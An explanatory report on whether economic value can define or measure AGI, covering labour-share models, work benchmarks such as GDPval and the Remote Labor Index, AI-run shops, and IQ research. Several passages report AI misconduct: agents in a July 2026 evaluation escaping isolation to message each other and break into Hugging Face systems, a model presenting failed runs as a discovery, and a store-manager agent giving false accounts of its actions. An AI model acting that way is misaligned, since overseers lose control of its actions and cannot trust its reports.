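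Earnings can also exaggerate differences in ability. In much office work, a single weak step can spoil the result, so employers may pay far more for someone slightly better. Patel observes that top AI researchers are worth billions of dollars to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, while the least capable people add almost nothing to such work. A machine that matched the median worker might therefore earn very little compared with one that was somewhat better.

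These problems affect any measure that counts money, such as profits or jobs weighted by pay. Nilsson's test avoids them by counting jobs, and work tests avoid them by comparing a machine's work with a professional's. But price still influences which tasks these tests include. Almost everyone can recognize a face, follow a conversation in a noisy room and cross a cluttered floor, so nobody earns a wage for these things alone, although engineers spent decades trying to make machines do them. Testing whole jobs partly makes up for this, because a waiter needs all three abilities. A test of separate paid tasks, such as writing reports, might require none of them.

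### The moving basket

Togelius mainly objects that machines change which work is valuable. If a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work will lose much of its value, and people will mostly stop doing it and do something else. A thousand years ago, nobody could have foreseen that so few people would work in agriculture, or that others would be management consultants, rheumatologists and software developers.

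For example, a village might have 100 workers who each earn $1 a day. Sixty of them grow food and 40 do everything else, so the villagers spend $60 of their $100 on food. Then someone invents farm machines that three workers can build and run, and the other 57 farmers become teachers, nurses and musicians. If everyone still earns $1 a day and the village eats as much as before, food now costs $3 a day and everything else costs $97. The machines do work that used to account for 60% of spending and now accounts for 3%.

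The fall is this large because the villagers do not buy more food when it becomes cheaper. Korinek and colleagues use a standard formula that allows people to buy more. If the work that machines take over starts with 60% of spending, and its cost falls to a fraction *c* of the original while other costs stay the same, its new share is

0.6*c*^(1−σ) / (0.6*c*^(1−σ) + 0.4)

Here σ measures how readily people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. When σ is 1, they buy just enough more to keep that good's share of spending constant. When σ is above 1, they buy enough more that its share rises. The cost of food in the village fell by 95%, so *c* is 0.05.

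| How buyers respond | Share of spending after a 95% fall in cost |
|---|---|
| They buy the same amount of food as before | 3% |
| σ = 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues assume | 25% |
| σ = 1 | 60% |
| σ = 2 | 97% |

So far, computing has been more like food than like the bottom row. Computers are everywhere, but according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP.

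Togelius finds it preposterous to claim that any technology could be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. But farmers replaced by tractors could move to offices because tractors cannot learn office work. A machine that learned new occupations as quickly as people do could learn that work too. The history of narrow machines shows that people's work changes in response to technology, but not that people could always find work they do better than a general machine.

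### Two repairs

One way to deal with the moving basket is to fix it at a certain year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a common forecasting threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers do so. Under a similar rule, the village's farm machines would keep their score of 60% however cheap food became.

But 60% is also most of the village's work, so harvesters might qualify as AGI under a definition that required only most of it. A definition based on a fixed basket of jobs therefore still needs Nilsson's condition that a single system can learn new jobs. The basket also becomes harder to interpret as the work behind a job title changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes economic definitions for not recording how to update the list of jobs.

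The other fix is to wait for the economy to adjust and then measure the share of spending that goes to work done by machines. The farm machines score only 3% on this measure, so they wouldn't count as AGI. To score above 50%, machines would probably have to take over much of the newer work as well.

Improving a machine can lower its score. Suppose AI takes over all office work, which starts with 60% of spending, and people keep the work that needs hands. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, AI's share of spending falls to 25% when the cost of its work falls by 95%, and to 1.5% when the cost falls by 99.99%. AI could therefore do every intellectual job in the economy almost for free and still score lower than the village's harvesters.

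In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, which is not a forecast, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, while workers' share of national income falls only from 60% to 45%. The share of today's work is closer to a measure of ability, though in this model it also depends on how widely firms use AI. A fixed set of tasks is better for judging intelligence, provided that testers measure what machines can do, because the score then changes only when the machines' abilities change.

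### Competence and coordination

A machine that can do a job may still not get it, because of licensing rules or because a manager wants a year of good results before trusting software with the accounts. A worker's value also depends on the organization around them. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of this that separates two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, for example by passing on information without losing important details.

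The example economy has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. Firms need both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which is low if either average is low. For a coder working alone, it is 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. When the economy has only coders, each earns 1.49 units. After the writers arrive, each coder earns 4.13 without getting better at coding. Two coordinators then join. They score only 1 at each task and would come last in an individual test, but they earn 2.41 because they make everyone else more productive.

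Imas and colleagues then add an AI that firms can copy as often as they like. Its competence is about 1.7, the same as the average person tested alone. Teams of people with complementary skills still reach 5, so everyone keeps their job. But wages fall, from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers, because the extra output lowers the price of what they sell. Employment figures would show no change, and testing the AI against individuals would exaggerate how well it could compete with a firm.

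Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before adding people makes each worker less productive. In the example, the best size is

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

where *y* is the members' average coordination score. Coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm has 6 members. At 0.95 the best size is 34, at 0.99 it is 174, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 1. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single giant AI firm could supply a very large market. AI could therefore become much more skilled while firms stayed small, and then transform the economy suddenly once it crossed the coordination threshold. Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before they appear in employment or the structure of markets.

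Imas and colleagues think AI is still poor at coordination. They cite experiments in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, for instance because they lost information when handing over work. They also mention a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would grade them. About 700 agents then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This is an odd example of poor coordination, because hundreds of agents acted together, but their work did not help the people who had set the task.

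The model's formulas are only illustrative, and Imas and colleagues call this one "a little 'ad hoc'". Whether the model separates usefulness from intelligence depends on whether coordination counts as part of intelligence. Imas and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and treat coordination as one of an agent's capabilities. On that view, AI has had little effect on the economy so far partly because it lacks an ability to coordinate, and tests of a single AI system do not detect this.

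### Does slow adoption show missing ability?

In December 2025, Patel also blamed AI's modest economic effects on a missing ability, though a different one. He dismissed as "cope" the common explanation that firms take a long time to adopt any new technology. He quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who observed that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and that AGI would be able to do whatever they do. Patel thought human-like AI would fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Employers also risk choosing badly when they hire a stranger, whereas they could run another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. Patel concluded that if AI were as capable as people, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

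The comparison with immigrants works better for some jobs than for others. An immigrant video editor can start work right away, but an immigrant surgeon may first need years of exams and supervised practice. The surgeon can also hold a license and answer for mistakes in court, which software cannot. Slow adoption in medicine or law is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks the ability to do the work. Slow adoption is stronger evidence in lightly regulated work such as video editing. Patel's explanation that models cannot learn on the job as people do is plausible there.

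Slow adoption shows at most that AI is not a complete substitute for a worker. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks that remain with people "weak links" because they limit the gains from automating the rest. A machine might do 19 of the 20 steps in a job very well and still save the employer little if the remaining step takes a person most of the day.

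In December 2025, Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. By November 2026, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his view mainly because AI had made progress in mathematics, and much AI research also consists of problems whose results are easy to check.

Eleven days after announcing the change, Patel (2026) repeated his argument about adoption in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He still held that models' weakness at learning limits their productivity. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. But he now expected AI systems to do the research that would remove this weakness.

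### Revenue and consumer surplus

Patel's 2025 argument also used AI companies' revenue as evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the companies' revenue at roughly one ten-thousandth of that. The gap is now smaller. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is one six-hundredth of their pay.

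Revenue leaves out much of the value that customers receive. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most they would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $100 a month for a chatbot has a surplus of $80 if it costs $20, and $100 if it is free. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimated this surplus from how much money people would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month, which averaged $98. For 82 million American users, this came to about $97 billion in 2024, roughly 14 times the $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from such products in the United States. The ratio may have risen or fallen since then, because many more people now use AI and OpenAI's worldwide revenue alone is about seven times that $7 billion.

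Revenue can also understate growth in AI output when prices fall. According to an estimate in the newsletter Import AI, the AI sector's output was about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, adjusted for quality. Revenue grew only moderately, because the price of any given level of ability fell almost as fast as output rose. For example, if output grows 27-fold while revenue triples, the average price falls by 89%.

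Consumer surplus measures usefulness better than revenue does, but it doesn't measure intelligence any better. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median user would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. That is about 15 times the average later found for generative AI, but it doesn't mean that a search engine is 15 times as intelligent as a chatbot.

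### Is AGI an economic term?

Marcus regards economic definitions of AGI as "fundamentally misguided". He argues that even counting displaced jobs mixes facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition, and distracts from what it takes to build a powerful mind. He prefers to define AGI by the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports the same criticism, that economic value is not a cognitive property, and the common reply that the effects on work are what people care about. Marcus's criticism is convincing against measures based on profits or shares of spending, which can change while a machine's abilities stay the same, but less so against a test of whether one machine can learn and do many jobs, because learning a job takes cognitive ability.

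The blog 4gravitons argues, by contrast, that AGI makes sense only as an economic term. People solve many problems with rules of thumb, and no rule of thumb works for every problem, so a scientist should not expect to find a single general intelligence. But many intellectual tasks "seem to come bundled together", so a single product could cover many of them.

This argument depends on the claim that abilities come bundled together. Otherwise, companies would have to build a separate machine for each kind of task, and no single product could be called AGI. If a machine that can do some of the tasks can usually do the others, something must explain why, and a general ability is one possible explanation. The economic definition would then depend on the kind of question about cognition that Marcus wants researchers to ask.

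## How well do AI systems do paid work when it is tested?

Testers can measure how well AI systems do paid work before employers adopt them. They give a system tasks that people do for pay and hold its work to a professional standard. Scores have varied widely. In February 2026, the best systems matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in one test, GDPval, but on only 4% of the projects in another, the Remote Labor Index.

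### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover the kinds of work that contribute most to the American economy. It covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of GDP and, in each sector, about five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quotation, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim. Each task comes with the files it requires and a version completed by a professional, which took about seven hours on average.

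The published scores come from 220 of the tasks. Judges from the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's without being told which is which. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge thinks the AI's work is at least as good. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a rate of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

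The expert judges spent an average of over an hour on each comparison, but two judges agreed only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI system, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

A win-or-tie rate counts all losses equally, but an employer would care how bad each one was. When other experts reviewed tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

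Checking a machine's work can also use up most of the time it saves. Suppose a professional tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the task again from scratch if the result is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time this takes as

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for the review, *H* the time the professional would take alone, and *w* the model's win rate. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as a person, so *M* was between four and five minutes. With *H* at 404 minutes, *R* at 109 minutes and *w* at 39%, *T* comes to about 360 minutes, which saves only 11% of the professional's time. GPT-4o won so rarely that trying it would have wasted time.

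GDPval tasks are easier than jobs because someone has already worked out what needs doing. The account manager in the example receives the request, the prices and a description of the file to produce. In a real office, the manager might have to find out which price list is current, notice that the client has asked for the wrong product, and persuade a colleague to approve a discount. GDPval leaves out tasks that require conversations, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, for example by no longer telling the model where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A high score on GDPval is good evidence that a model can carry out a well-described piece of work, but much weaker evidence that it could do the whole job.

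### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI wanted to test AI systems on projects that clients had paid for. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the brief, the client's files and the work they had delivered (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

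Three people judge each result from the point of view of "a reasonable client". The AI passes if most of them think the client would accept its work and that the work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that judges can agree on which projects succeeded, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers partly addressed this problem by checking every success again.

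| Date | AI system | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The six projects that Manus completed at launch were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. The first systems' successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, reports and interactive charts. Their failures were often basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

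The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) had given the best rate as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. With only 240 projects, the measured rate could differ from the true one by four or five points by chance, so the difference between Clark's figure and the July one is unimportant. The rise since October is much too large to be due to chance.

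Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Systems tested in July had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticized each draft, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use, and $50 for the others. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had extra time and software when it scored only about 4%, so much of the improvement probably comes from better models.

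Like Nilsson's list of jobs, the index compares a machine with a whole market of specialists, so a machine with a low score may still be as versatile as a person. If the 23 categories were the same size, a freelancer who could do every project in two of them and none in the rest would score about 9%. Fable 5 scored higher than that in July, and its developer has since released newer versions.

### The AI judge

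Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge that opened the files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept them. The testers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human judges had. It then overstated the success of two newer models by a factor of two to three, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%.

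The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. It could therefore help a developer tell whether a new model is better than the last one, but not whether clients would accept its work.

One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this, which takes some of the same skills as making one. An AI judge is therefore likely to miss the mistakes that AI workers make. OpenAI's automated judge for GDPval was closer to human judges, agreeing with them 66% of the time, but it mostly graded documents.

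### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure of progress, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how often a model succeeds at each. They then fit a curve of the form

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log *t* = *a*/*b*. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model can work for only two hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

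In March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2025, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, with a wide margin of error, and newer models have much longer horizons. The measure is popular because it converts scores on very different tests into hours, a familiar unit.

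METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This makes *b* in METR's formula close to zero or negative. If *b* is zero, the horizon does not exist. If *b* is slightly negative, the formula implies that a model which fails most short projects would succeed at more than half of the projects above some enormous length.

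The kind of work mattered more than its length. The models could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours. On GDPval, however, win rates were highest for tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily for longer ones. Most of those tasks involve research and writing, so length may be a reasonable guide to difficulty within similar kinds of work but not across very different ones. A long time horizon in software is therefore strong evidence of progress in software, but employers cannot use it to predict how long a project the same model could handle in architecture or music.

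### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and both included GPT-5. Its win rate was 39% on GDPval, and its automation rate was 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. In both tests, people compared its work with a professional's, so a difference in basic method cannot explain much of the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
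|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Past freelance projects |
| Typical result | Text, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5, autumn 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Brand and Burnham mention two explanations, the longer projects and the models' general weakness with images and sound. The second is more convincing now that longer projects have turned out to be no harder for the models than shorter ones. The Remote Labor Index mainly includes work that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design and video, while more than half of GDPval's tasks are research. Language models learn mostly from text and have had much less practice operating a video editor.

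The models were also at a disadvantage because their software was worse than what a human freelancer would have used. They worked on computers running Linux, which cannot run some standard design programs, such as Photoshop, so they had to use weaker substitutes. Other systems relied on separate AI programs to generate video, and their work had those programs' faults, such as garbled lettering.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of the economy AI could automate. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require a team or conversations with the client, as well as some kinds of programming. GDPval's 220 scored tasks cover about 14% of the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for the occupations in GDPval. The first models tested on the Remote Labor Index would have scored higher if it had included more reports and fewer animations.

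A third test, APEX-Agents, gives some idea of how much an untidy workplace affects models' scores. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours each. The model has to find what it needs among duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, even though the tasks are mostly text and much shorter than GDPval's. Part of the difference from GDPval may arise because the test's designers revised the tasks to make them hard for AI, and because an AI judge marks the answers against a list of facts. But the result fits GDPval's finding that models do worse when they have to work out the context for themselves.

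### Tests of one organization's work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested AI systems on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate parts of his job and found that AI failed at every task he chose. In a larger test in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

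Epoch's staff graded the results against rubrics, lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

This does not mean that they could do 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that decide whether the work is any use. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Planning, running and writing up the experiment might satisfy many items on a rubric, but the conclusion was wrong. Fable 5.1 made a graph so crowded with information that readers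 would have struggled to see the point, though it had many examples of Epoch's style to copy.

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision. But a new employee's first draft would usually come back with comments too. The test shows that the models could not do the tasks alone in one attempt, but not how they would compare with a new employee whose first draft was reviewed in the same way.

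The set of tasks in this test also changes over time. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Because tasks are removed in this way, the average score could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the work, so a record of the removed tasks would be as informative as the score.

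Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason not to let AI systems judge these tests.

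The 17-point gap suggests that the index does not measure something that matters at Epoch, perhaps the judgment to decide what is worth reporting. But a small set of tasks from one employer cannot show that Fable 5.2 does better work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite order the same month, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scoring 16.4% on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. The models' safety systems blocked some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, which lowered both scores.

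### Agents' Last Exam

The broadest of these tests, *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), is meant to sample almost every kind of non-physical work. It contains more than 1,000 tasks that over 250 experts helped develop. They cover 55 fields in 13 groups of industries, based on the US government's classification of occupations. The tasks are long, and testers can verify their outcomes, so the scores depend less on taste than GDPval's do. When the test launched in June 2026, AI systems fully completed an average of less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

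That figure combines many pairings of model and harness, so the best pairing may have done better than 1%. It also covers only the hardest tier and includes no credit for nearly finished jobs. The designers plan to keep adding tasks and industries, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for the test. But scores from different years will be comparable only if the testers also keep a fixed set of tasks.

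Requiring a verifiable outcome also has a drawback. Developers can most easily train models on tasks with one correct result, because a computer can check millions of attempts. Deciding which of five findings deserves the headline is harder to check, and the models did this badly at Epoch. A test that leaves out such decisions may eventually overstate how much of a job AI can do, even if scores are very low at first.

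Kan and colleagues criticize both GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* for choosing fields by their share of the economy or their place in an official list of occupations. They would rather test the fields where the most advanced models will be most valuable, so GDPx leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for a company deciding which model to buy for expensive work. But it makes the test less suited to measuring general intelligence, because it covers fewer kinds of work and gives extra weight to those that developers are already trying hardest to master.

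### Running a business

Even a hundred-hour project ends when the worker hands it over, but a shopkeeper has to deal with the results of earlier decisions, such as stock that nobody wants. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) argues that tests which grade only a finished product cannot show whether an AI system can keep track of hundreds of connected jobs, recover from unexpected failures or learn from its own record.

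Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests how well AI models run a simulated vending machine business. The model starts with $500 and a machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the money over many simulated months, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once, but its worst run lost money, ending with $476. In one run it wrongly decided that the business had closed, and then reported the continuing $2 charges to the FBI as a crime. The models' breakdowns showed no clear connection with how full their memory was, so running out of memory was not the main cause.

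Averages are therefore a poor guide to whether an owner could leave such a system unsupervised. A human manager who earned less but never lost track of the business might be a better choice. The simulation is also easier than running a real business, because simulated customers do not haggle or play tricks.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers in Project Vend. In spring 2025 a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. It found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic reported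 in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly made a profit, though employees could still talk them into bad deals. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafes within about a year.

One test is Andon Market, a store that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Labs gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna controls the stock, the prices and dealings with suppliers, while human employees greet customers and fill the shelves. The test therefore separates management from physical work, unlike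 Nilsson's employment test.

Luna soon made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders for things the shop did not need, including candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a summary of press reports in a database of AI incidents, records that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

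The shop's profits or losses would be weak evidence of its manager's ability. An experienced person could also lose money in an expensive neighborhood with a lease they had not chosen, and there is no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The founders say in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they want to learn how AI models behave in situations they expect to become common. The manager's individual mistakes are more useful for that purpose than the shop's financial results. Ordering too many candles or leaving a shift uncovered is a mistake whatever the rent is. Avoiding such mistakes requires keeping track of a situation for weeks, which neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests.

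## How is human intelligence measured, and does it predict success at work?

Psychologists have spent a century comparing people's intelligence test scores with how well they do their jobs and how much they earn, so they know roughly how strong the link is. This research is the nearest precedent for treating useful work as evidence of intelligence.

### How a test produces a score

An intelligence test combines short tasks of different kinds. On the Wechsler scale for adults, one of the best known, people define words, do sums in their heads, repeat strings of digits and arrange blocks to match a pattern. The variety keeps any one ability, such as a large vocabulary, from deciding the result.

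The number of correct answers means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions are. The publisher therefore first gives the test to a large sample of people who represent the population. Their results, called norms, show what is usual at each age. In simplified form, a person's IQ is

IQ = 100 + 15(*x* − *m*)/*s*

where *x* is the person's result, *m* the average for their age group, and *s* the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's results are spread. If the average is 40 points and the standard deviation is 8, someone with 48 points has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of people. Someone with 56 points has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98%.

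An IQ is therefore a rank among people, not an amount of intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 130 does not have 30% more intelligence than the average person. If everyone improved equally, the publisher would collect new norms and the average would be 100 again. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, describes intelligence in this sense as a variable "invented mainly to characterize how people differ from one another". The ranking is fairly stable. When people took a test twice, about six months apart, their scores correlated at 0.83 on average.

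### One factor from many tests

The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. He published the finding in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), and researchers have repeated it many times since. According to Strenze, John Carroll reanalyzed 460 data sets in 1993 and found that tests of different abilities almost always correlate positively. This wasn't inevitable, because people who spent their time on words might have been worse with numbers.

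Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, *g*. On his theory, a score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*, and if two tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and block patterns at 0.48, and arithmetic and block patterns at 0.42. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and block patterns, then

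*ab* = 0.56, *ac* = 0.48, *bc* = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.56 × 0.48/0.42 = 0.64, so *a* is 0.8, which makes *b* 0.7 and *c* 0.6. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of variation that *g* accounts for, which are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. This is typical of real tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a range of 40% to 60% for the largest single component.

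Three positive correlations usually yield three loadings whether or not Spearman was right, so checking his theory requires a fourth test. Suppose a test of general knowledge correlates at 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with block patterns. Both figures imply that general knowledge has a loading of 0.5. Vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, so the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If they actually correlate at 0.65, they must share something besides *g*, perhaps what people learn from reading.

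Psychologists found many clusters like this. Raymond Cattell, for instance, distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes as the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired over time. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which guides the design of many current tests, arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, working memory, processing speed, and visual and auditory processing. One recent definition of AGI uses these broad abilities as a checklist. The top level is *g*, though John Horn, one of the three psychologists the model is named after, doubted that it corresponded to any real ability.

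### What g might be

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy that powers all intellectual work. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts that later researchers proposed mental speed instead. If there is a single cause of this kind, "general intelligence" refers to something real inside a person, and scientists could in principle find it in the brain and look for something similar in a machine.

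In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes and each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 640, arithmetic 490 and block patterns 360. Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 314 processes, so the correlation between them will be 314/√(640 × 490), or 0.56. The other two correlations will be 0.48 and 0.42, as before. This imaginary mind has no general ability, but Spearman's method would still produce a *g* factor with the same loadings.

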